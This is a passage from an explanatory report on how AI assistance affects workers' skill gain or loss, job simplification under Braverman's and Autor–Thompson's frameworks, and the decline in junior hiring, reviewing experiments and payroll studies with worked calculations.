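Outside software, few companies seem to be close to Anthropic's way of working. The one in five American workers who told Epoch AI that they delegate work to AI may still be asking a chatbot for one piece of analysis at a time. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of nearly 550 American business leaders, some 80 per cent said their organisation was mature in basic automation, but only 28 per cent said it was mature in automation that also involved agents. Of those pursuing agents, 12 per cent expected the return they wanted within three years, compared with 45 per cent for basic automation.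 Agents have improved a great deal since then, so executives may well be more optimistic now.

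## Whether assisted workers lose or gain skill

A person who supervises an AI agent has to recognise its mistakes, and people usually learn to do that by doing the work themselves. If AI does more of the work, experienced workers could lose skills and beginners could fail to gain them. People could also learn from AI, much as a trainee learns from a good colleague.

The quality of work done with AI depends on the tool as well as the person, so it can't show whether the person is gaining or losing skill. Researchers therefore take the AI away and compare its users with similar people who never had it. The table shows invented test scores, out of 100, for four groups of accountants.

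| What happened | Before | With AI | Later, without AI | Similar people who never had AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Skill not acquired | 30 | 75 | 35 | 60 |
| Better work only while the tool is there | 30 | 75 | 30 | 30 |
| Learning from AI | 30 | 75 | 60 | 45 |

Skill loss means workers become worse, when unaided, at something they could once do. Learners who work with AI can also fail to acquire a skill that unaided practice would have given them. If AI improves people's work only while they are using it, they are no worse off afterwards than colleagues who worked without AI, because those colleagues did not learn the task either.

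All three groups that started at 30 score 75 with AI, so a manager who saw only their finished work would think they were equally skilled. Testing them without AI would show that the accountants who went from 30 to 35 had learned a little, but the manager would have to compare them with colleagues who reached 60 to see how much they had missed.

AI companies' usage records are of little help in determining whether assisted workers lose or gain skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that these records cover a great many people but mostly show them using abilities they already have. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

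### Better work without more knowledge

The clearest example of better work that depended on the tool comes from BCG consultants who solved data-science problems with ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues report results for 573 consultants. Before the tasks, one group had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, while the control group learned to use public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then received two of three 90-minute tasks.

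Consultants who had both ChatGPT and some coding skill matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more than the control group. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

Equal scores could mean that both groups learned the same amount or that neither learned anything. Three hours is also a short time to learn statistics. The German IT apprentices who used ChatGPT likewise understood their tasks about as well as those who worked without it.

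This result does the consultants little harm, because BCG would normally give such work to a data scientist. The danger is that an employer mistakes the finished analysis for expertise and asks the consultant to check the next one alone.

### Learning less from the same task

Programmers often have to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

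The group with AI scored 50 per cent and the control group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the study took place. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though Anthropic describes it as 17 per cent lower. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

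This result concerns skill that participants didn't gain, rather than skill they lost, because none of them knew Trio beforehand. It also isn't limited to beginning programmers. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how Trio fails. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

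| How the programmer used AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |

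The programmers who asked only about concepts learned roughly as much as those who had no AI, and they were not slow. But the programmers chose their own ways of working, so those who asked good questions may be people who would have learned more anyway. The best score also comes from only two people.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments on simpler tasks. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised trials that lasted about 15 minutes each. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions. The assistant already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups worked on three more problems alone.

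| Experiment | Solved: earlier AI access (%) | Solved: no AI (%) | Skipped: earlier AI access (%) | Skipped: no AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second trial | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could pass this test by copying answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second trial tested and selected participants before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

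The remaining gap probably isn't skill loss in the usual sense, because adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes. Some of it may come from missed practice, since the control group had just worked through 11 problems alone. Some of it comes from lower effort. If people would have solved every problem they skipped, skipping would account for roughly half of the gap in each trial. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before.

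Participants also had no reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers, whereas Helen can't skip a monthly report just because her assistant is down. The test came immediately after the AI was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

In the second trial, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This fits the pattern among the programmers, but here too people chose how to use the AI. Those who reported not using it solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, although the two groups had worked in much the same way. People who decline help evidently differ from those who accept it, so part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may also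 come from differences between the people.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

To find skill loss, researchers need to study people who were already good at something. The best-known example comes from medicine, where endoscopists use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Much of the checking done in offices is similar, because someone looks through a lot of normal material for a rare problem.

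*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 examinations they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

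The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI, so a change of season or a trend already under way could explain some of the fall. After the centres introduced AI, the patients they still examined without it may also have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The review calls the result an early signal, which seems right.

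A Norwegian study did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Inexperienced endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was withdrawn. Allowing for differences between patients, their rate after AI was about the same as before. The rate for experienced endoscopists stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent.

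These results are weaker evidence against skill loss than they first appear. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian count also leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss.

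Pedersen and colleagues suggest how to reconcile the two studies. When the Polish endoscopists worked without AI, they were still using it in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Relying on AI might make people less watchful while they keep using it, and the effect might fade after they stop. That would help someone who gives up AI, but an office worker who uses an assistant for some tasks every day is more like the Polish endoscopists.

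### Gains that outlast the tool

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied support agents whose AI assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. The researchers used these outages to check whether agents had learned from the assistant's suggestions or merely copied them.

Agents who lost the assistant after a month were hardly faster than before they had it. Those who lost it after three months finished chats faster than they used to, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. They may have learned by trying new replies and seeing how customers responded. Before they had the assistant, their training consisted of brief weekly sessions in which managers reviewed a few conversations.

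*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) concludes that the assistant did not deskill the workforce. Agents' chats during outages of the assistant are good evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but the estimates of how much agents learned are shaky. Chats were 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages than before the assistant arrived, compared with 10 to 15 per cent shorter when it was working. Learning can't explain why agents would be faster without help than with it, so the chats during outages were probably easier or different in some other way. The study also had no measure of whether agents solved the customer's problem during an outage, so the shorter chats weren't necessarily better.

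A trial with patent lawyers directly tested the quality of their unaided work. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, randomly choosing who received an AI drafting tool. Independent attorneys marked the work without knowing who had the tool. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days. The second gain would put an average lawyer with AI ahead of about 65 per cent of those without it.

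After 90 days, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. Those who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better on average, according to the newsletter The Signal. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the gain came from senior lawyers. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor took this as a warning to young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence".

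The warning is sensible, because junior lawyers' drafts improved most with AI while their own judgment, on average, did not. But the finding about juniors rests on very few people. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the numbers. Only 24 lawyers with less than seven years' experience took the unaided test, and just seven of them were in the control group. For groups of 17 and 7, the margin of error on the difference is roughly:

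1.96 × √(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations

The gain among senior lawyers was 0.45. The trial would probably have missed a gain of the same size among juniors, and a few unusual scores could have produced the wider spread. It is therefore too early to say that AI teaches experts and not beginners. Of the 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete the trial, so those who remained in the two groups may no longer have been alike. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, though the unaided result for juniors does not favor it.

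Some evidence suggests that beginners can benefit too. In a randomised trial of about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, some used AI from the outset. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, discusses the surprising result that these students did better at later stages even after they lost access to AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the other students used AI as a final editor, so they were not an ordinary control group. The early users had also summarised the legal materials with AI's help, so they may have understood this one case better at the next stage without becoming more skilled at handling others.

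### How young professionals learn with AI at work

In experiments, researchers control when people can use AI, but workers usually choose for themselves. Two doctoral researchers in Montréal, Éliane Racine and Lesly Nzeusseu Kouamou, asked 26 professionals aged 22 to 35 to log their AI use for a week and then interviewed them. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) describes the results.

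Some participants used AI as a tutor. One had little experience of infrastructure and used AI to learn what she needed for a project in that field. Another asked AI questions to avoid pestering colleagues. Without AI, they might not have asked their questions at all, and they probably would not have spent hours in careful practice instead. A learner in that position gains something from asking AI that a laboratory comparison would miss.

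Many participants also worried about becoming dependent on AI or losing their edge, and some Anthropic engineers share this concern. Some did tasks without AI because they thought they wouldn't learn them otherwise. The people who seemed to get the most out of AI questioned its answers and checked the results.

The study did not test anyone's skills, so it can't establish whether these habits work. Nearly two-thirds of the participants had a master's degree, and people who agree to keep a log may be unusually thoughtful about how they work. The study shows that some workers notice the trade-off between speed and learning and act on it. Acting on it is harder when a manager expects everyone to work at the speed AI allows, and some participants said their organisation had new expectations of them because of the time they saved.

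### Why the results differ

The evidence only partly supports the popular theory that people learn from explanations and not from ready-made answers. The trials by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin fit it, although neither assigned people to get explanations or answers. But the support agents mostly received ready-made replies and seem to have learned from them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes another exception. People who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples put in less effort, yet they later wrote better letters alone than people who had received feedback from human editors.

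How workers use an answer may affect their skill more than whether it comes with an explanation. A support agent has to read a suggested reply and decide whether to send it, then sees how the customer reacts, and may well face the same problem again that week. A programmer can paste in code without reading it and, if it runs, move on without knowing why it works.

Experience probably matters too. Senior patent lawyers can compare the AI's draft with their own view and notice when it contains a better idea, while a beginner may have nothing to compare it with. The relevant experience seems to be quite specific, since most of the programmers in the Trio trial had coded for years and still learned less about the new library with AI. The support study can't show whether experience matters, because its outage analysis divides agents by how closely they followed suggestions, not by experience.

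Short experiments can miss both gains and losses in skill. The agents' unaided gains were visible after three months but not after one, so a 15-minute experiment would have missed them. A loss may also be slow to appear. Helen has written accounts for years and won't forget how in a week, but she might after five years of editing drafts. None of the randomised trials described here lasted longer than three months, so they provide very little evidence about what happens over a career.

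The amount of practice also differs between experiments and jobs. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone the same two tasks. At work, a programmer who finishes sooner may go on to another task. If AI halves what she learns from each task but lets her do twice as many, she learns as much as before. The extra tasks won't help if they are all of a kind she already knows, or if she hands the difficult part to the AI every time.

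### Designs meant to preserve skill

Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft tested software that makes people plan before AI writes for them. They asked 297 knowledge workers to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, a random half used a version that asked them to specify what the brief was for and break the work into parts before it wrote anything. For the second brief, everyone used an ordinary assistant.

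The planning questions led to better briefs. People who had answered them also wrote a better second brief without the questions, and gave the assistant clearer goals. Three days later, they appeared to remember more of the topics they had written about. But they found the first task more demanding and rated the assistant as less helpful than the other group did. A software company that designs its product around user ratings might therefore remove the feature that helps people most.

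People still had an assistant when they wrote the second brief, so the lasting improvement was in how they worked with AI. The experiment did not test whether they could write a better brief alone. They wrote both briefs in the same session, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, which makes it easier to pick out favourable results unintentionally. The planning questions are a promising way to teach people to direct AI, but there is no evidence yet that they preserve the ability to write.

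Other designs withhold the answer. In an earlier trial that Liu and colleagues cite, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer learning modes of this kind. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting AI gained most on a later task without it.

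Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will solve the problem, because the temptation to ask for the answer is always there. A trainee with a deadline in an hour is likely to turn the learning mode off. Employers could ease that pressure by setting aside some work for trainees to do alone. They could also copy the outage test by occasionally having staff do a familiar task without AI. Comparing the results over time would at least reveal a large decline in skill before a real outage did.

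### When losing a skill matters

Few accountants can add up a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors did, but their clients are no worse off, because calculators are almost always available and almost never wrong. Practising the old skill is mostly a waste of time when a tool is that dependable.

Detecting an AI's error is different, because people need this ability precisely when the tool fails. Suppose that Helen reads all 200 of her agents' reports, ten of which contain a mistake:

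mistakes that get through = mistakes the AI makes × share that Helen misses

If she catches 80 per cent of the ten mistakes, two reach the finance director. If her judgment fades and she catches only half, five do. A new model that makes four mistakes instead of ten would bring the number back down to two, even if her skill never recovered. Better AI can therefore make up for worse checking, but only if the remaining mistakes are no harder to spot. They may well be harder, since an improved model is likely to get rid of the obvious ones first.

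The evidence so far on how using AI affects people's ability to check work is mixed. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors, but they were new to what they were checking. Among the senior patent lawyers, who knew the material, those who had used AI were better at correcting someone else's draft. Employers would therefore be prudent to worry more about trainees than about experienced staff, although the patent trial included too few juniors to prove that trainees are at greater risk.

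Even mental arithmetic is somewhat useful for checking answers. Helen doesn't need to work out 37 × 46 in her head, but she should notice that 17,020 can't be right, because 40 × 50 is only 2,000. People who learned arithmetic before they had a calculator can usually make that estimate. Liu and colleagues argue that fractions matter for a similar reason, because students who never master them struggle with algebra later. Beginners may still have to learn a skill that experienced workers can safely stop using.

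## Whether jobs come to require more or less expertise

Job simplification happens when the tasks left in a job need less expertise than before, even if the worker has lost no ability. Suppose Helen's employer has an AI system analyse the monthly accounts and write the commentary, and asks her only to chase missing receipts. She could still analyse the accounts, but her employer could now replace her with somebody who never studied accounting.

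AI can also make a job require more expertise. If it takes over the receipts and the routine commentary, Helen might spend her week deciding how to account for disputed contracts. Her job would then demand more expertise, even if she got worse at writing commentary without AI for lack of practice. Tests of what workers can do without AI therefore can't show whether jobs are becoming simpler. Pay, hiring and the remaining tasks are better evidence.

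### Braverman and the simplified job

Much of the debate about deskilling goes back to Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. They study how skilled workers do a job, move that knowledge into instructions and machines, and leave workers with narrow tasks that take little training. Employers can then hire people at lower wages, and these workers have less power to resist because they don't understand the whole process. Braverman thought this was happening to clerks as well as factory workers.

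Some companies that use Claude fit Braverman's description closely. Their managers asked experts to write down how they review documents so that an agent could review them instead. But Braverman expected jobs in general to become simpler, and many office jobs have come to require more expertise since computers arrived.

### Which tasks the machine takes

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offer an explanation for why the same technology simplifies some jobs and makes others more demanding. They start from two assumptions. One is that tasks come in bundles, so everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. Professionals file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. The other is that people can do any task at or below their level of expertise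 but none above it. Expertise keeps people who lack it out of an occupation, and it earns extra pay because it is scarce.

Suppose a job has three equally important tasks, which need 2, 2 and 8 units of expertise, for an average of 4. If a machine takes over the two easy tasks, the average rises to 8, and Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise and fewer people to qualify. If it takes over the hard task instead, the average falls to 2. Many more people can then do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

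It is less obvious why fewer people would qualify, since anyone who could do the hard task before can still do it. One likely reason is that real offices don't divide tasks evenly. A beginner may do mostly the easy ones and pass the rest to a colleague, so the beginner's role disappears when the easy tasks do.

Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both had routine tasks that were easy to computerise. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that needed specialised knowledge. It also took over inventory clerks' routine tasks, such as checking prices, but those were the expert part of their job, and the work that remained was mostly counting, stocking and weighing.

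| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson (2026) report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that accounting clerks' inflation-adjusted pay rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks were better paid at the start, but their inflation-adjusted pay fell by 13 per cent while their numbers rose by 175 per cent.

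Other explanations are possible for each occupation. Online shopping created a lot of warehouse work, though higher demand alone should have raised inventory clerks' pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that cheaper bookkeeping may have met all the demand for it. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If an office has five clerks on $11 an hour and five on $15, and the lower-paid five leave, the average rises from $13 to $15.

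In a wider test, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English and typical of a particular field. This method could overrate simple tasks described in jargon, but the ratings did predict pay.

Occupations that lost easy tasks or gained hard ones tended to see pay rise and employment fall, while those that lost hard tasks or gained easy ones saw the opposite. The number of tasks mattered separately. Occupations that gained tasks employed more people at higher pay, and those that lost tasks employed fewer people, although their pay did not fall. Knowing how many of a job's tasks AI can do is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to its pay.

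Customer support shows how hard the rule is to apply today. One company might have a chatbot answer simple questions about passwords and delivery dates, which leaves its staff with disputed refunds and angry customers. The job becomes more expert, so the rule predicts fewer and better-paid agents. Another company might give its staff an assistant that suggests answers to difficult questions. With it, new agents can match more experienced colleagues who don't have one, so the company can hire from a wider pool and pay less. Many companies will do both, and the rule doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

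### The hope of wider expertise and its price

As Quartz describes Autor's hopeful argument, computers made information easy to get, which gave more decision-making power to "elite experts", the minority of American adults with degrees. He thinks AI could now let more workers take on high-stakes decisions that are reserved for people such as doctors and lawyers.

Some evidence supports this. The German apprentices did much better with ChatGPT on tasks beyond their training, and Humlum and Vestergaard see support for Autor's view in the Danish chatbot users who moved into better-paid occupations. In a study of coding agents, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, but that experts had only a modest lead over intermediate users. The experts may have attempted harder tasks, though, which would make the lead look smaller than it is.

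The main objection follows from Autor's own work with Thompson. When technology takes over a job's specialised tasks, MIT Sloan explains, the job may become easier to enter, and the extra competition can push wages down. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 for a simple contract, and a paralegal would otherwise earn $80 in the time it takes to write one. If AI lets paralegals write these contracts and competition lowers the price to $120, the paralegal gains $40, the client saves $80 and the lawyer loses $80.

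The hopeful case and the objection can therefore both be right, because they concern different people. But if AI made the contract easy enough for anyone to write, the price would fall further and the paralegal's gain would disappear. A client who could get a sound contract directly from the AI would pay neither the paralegal nor the lawyer. Autor's hope depends on AI letting more people do expert work while still requiring some expertise, which becomes harder to sustain as the technology improves.

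New kinds of work might create demand for expertise that few people have yet. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three co-authors, who found that people doing new work earn a premium because the expertise it needs is scarce. Factories built in the United States during the Second World War, for example, seem to have moved local people into better-paid, more expert jobs. AI has not clearly had this effect so far. Danish workers with new AI-related tasks had seen no significant gain in pay by the end of 2024.

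### Anthropic's estimate of which tasks go

In January 2026, Anthropic estimated what would happen to jobs if AI took over the tasks that people already bring to Claude. O*NET, the American catalogue of tasks, doesn't list the education each task requires, so Anthropic trained a statistical model to predict it from the task's wording, using the education typical of each occupation as a guide. For instance, legal secretaries typically need 12 years of schooling, but the model predicted that their task of searching for relevant laws and court decisions requires 17.7 years, because it resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

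The researchers estimated that the average task in the economy requires 13.2 years of education, while the average task seen in Claude conversations requires 14.4. When they removed the tasks seen in Claude conversations from each occupation and recalculated its average, the education required fell for most occupations.

| Occupation | Tasks removed (years of schooling) | Tasks left (years of schooling) |
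|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field (18.7); reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production (13.5) |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5); calculating costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8); comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architects; meeting boards |

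If travel agents did only the four tasks in the table, the average would fall from 12.6 years to 11.75. Real estate managers' jobs would become more demanding, because the tasks left to them need more professional judgement. Under Autor and Thompson's rule, there would be more travel agents, earning less, and fewer real estate managers, earning more. Anthropic mentions some historical evidence against this rule, from a study which found that pay and employment both fell in occupations whose tasks new patents could automate.

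The estimate is best read as a thought experiment. A task could count as covered if it appeared in as few as 15 of a million conversations, which is far too few to show that AI has taken it over. Claude also tends to do worst on the most complex tasks it gets, so experts may still have to do them or check the results. The calculation leaves out that checking and any other new task.

Schooling is also a poor measure of expertise. Wiring a circuit breaker takes skill but not many years at school. Teachers' jobs count as simplified because Claude can help with grading and advising students but can't lecture in person or manage a classroom, though few teachers would call those last two tasks the easy parts of the job. Anthropic (2026) adds that it isn't necessarily predicting simpler jobs, since the labour market could adjust in ways its analysis leaves out.

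### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Jobs may also come to require more expertise because employers stop hiring people who don't have it yet. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, track this with American payroll records from the company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

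They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest:

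shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Nearly half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young people's jobs in exposed occupations disappeared. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

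The employment gap for young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the August update, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI is better at applying knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than at replacing what people learn through practice. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on written knowledge and rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice.

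That looks like what happened to accounting clerks, when easy tasks disappeared and employers wanted people who could do the rest. But Autor and Thompson's rule also predicts higher pay for those who remain, and base pay has barely changed. Pay may be slow to adjust, and the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The main rival explanation is interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made firms cautious about hiring. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the same researchers argue that higher rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring suffered most. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. That last result relies on records of Claude conversations, which match poorly with workers'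 own accounts of their AI use.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not say that AI caused the decline. More and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some periods before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. This could mean that demand for graduates fell for some other reason, or that AI affects graduates' jobs most, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. An Anthropic study, described by TechInformed, found a 14 per cent drop in the hiring of young workers into exposed jobs, but the result was barely statistically significant.

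### The Danish test

The similar decline in Denmark was no steeper in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that total employment, wages, hiring and departures followed the same trends in these workplaces as in others, even where employers also provided a company chatbot and training. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors respond that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also has problems. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and their growth would hide any jobs it replaced. The comparison can also miss firms that hire less because they expect AI to do the work later, or because they have lost customers to a rival that uses AI.

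These objections are reasonable, but they would have to cancel out almost exactly to produce such flat results across so many measures. A bigger limitation is that the Danish data end in December 2024, when few workers used agents, and the American gap has grown since. The Danish study is good evidence that adopting chatbots did not directly reduce junior hiring in their first two years, but it can't explain what has happened in the United States in 2026.

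### Junior hiring at Anthropic

A more recent case is Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors fell from 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers reported hiring less because of AI, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Managers also put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to carry out a plan.

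Wallstreetcn reports that teams which used Claude heavily found that it could do more and more of the basic coding and bug-fixing. Outside engineering, an administrative assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said the team was moving from entry-level tasks to planning and coordination.

Juniors' share of Anthropic's new technical jobs fell from 27 to 9 per cent, but the company tripled in size in a year, so it almost certainly employs more junior technical staff than it did in early 2025. Technical staff went from 61 to 56 per cent of all employees, and juniors went from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff. For every 100 employees at the start, about 13 were junior technical staff (0.61 × 0.21 × 100). Those 100 have become 300, of whom about 24 are junior technical staff (0.56 × 0.14 × 300), though the figures may not cover exactly the same months. A company that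 hired in the same proportions but wasn't growing would offer very few places to beginners.

Some Claude customers also plan to hire fewer people, but Anthropic is still an extreme case. Experienced engineers want to work there, so it can be choosier about juniors than most employers can.

### Who pays for learning

Beginners have traditionally paid for part of their training by doing simple but useful work. A trainee accountant reconciles bank statements, and a senior colleague corrects the mistakes and explains the harder cases. If AI does the reconciling, the employer loses a reason to have the trainee there. The cost to the employer is:

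net cost of a trainee = pay + supervision − value of the trainee's work

Suppose a trainee accountant earns $50,000 a year, takes up $10,000 of a senior colleague's time and does work worth $45,000. Training her costs the employer $15,000 a year, or $30,000 over two years. If AI can do the same work for $5,000 a year, her work is worth only $5,000, and the two-year cost rises to $110,000. If she brings in $20,000 a year more than she costs once trained, the employer needs five and a half years to recover its money instead of a year and a half, and she may leave for a competitor long before then.

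Each firm would therefore prefer to hire people whom another firm has trained. If they all do this, the supply of experienced accountants eventually shrinks, and no single firm can prevent that by training more people. The shortage may take a decade to appear, and until then hiring fewer juniors looks like a saving.

Trainees could cover the cost by accepting lower pay, but that would favour people with savings or wealthy parents. Employers could ask trainees to repay the cost if they leave early, or share the expense across an industry. Governments could subsidise training places, as many already do for apprenticeships. Anthropic's measures for its own staff include company shares and moves to other roles, but the company acknowledges in its report that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". It also calls for government policy on retraining and income support.

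AI could also make training cheaper. An assistant could help a trainee do more advanced and therefore more valuable work, and if it answers her questions well, she needs less of a senior colleague's time. In the example, the cost of training would return to its original level if the trainee could do $45,000 worth of harder work with AI's help. Experiments on learning have had mixed results, so it is uncertain whether she would also learn enough to work without AI. Employers would also have to believe they will still need experienced accountants when she finishes training.

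## Whether the arrangement can last: the case for "always" and the case against

An employer that trains an accountant today is betting that it will still want her in the 2030s. If AI does the accounts alone by then, the employer loses its bet and permanence fails, however many accountants use an assistant now. People who expect the partnership to last rarely spell out their reasons in full, but they need something like these four premises:

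1. A person with AI does better work than AI alone.
2. The improvement is worth more than the person's time costs.
3. Where it isn't, the law, clients or liability for mistakes still require a person.
4. As AI takes over old tasks, new ones appear for people to do.

An employer has a commercial reason to keep a person on a task only if she improves the result and the improvement covers her pay. A legal requirement can keep her there even if neither is true. New tasks could also keep Helen employed even if she lost all her current ones. Any of these conditions could hold in 2026 but no longer hold in 2036.

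### Whether a person still improves on AI alone

Most of the experiments described so far compared people who had AI with people who did not. To test whether the arrangement can last, researchers also need to know how well the AI does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

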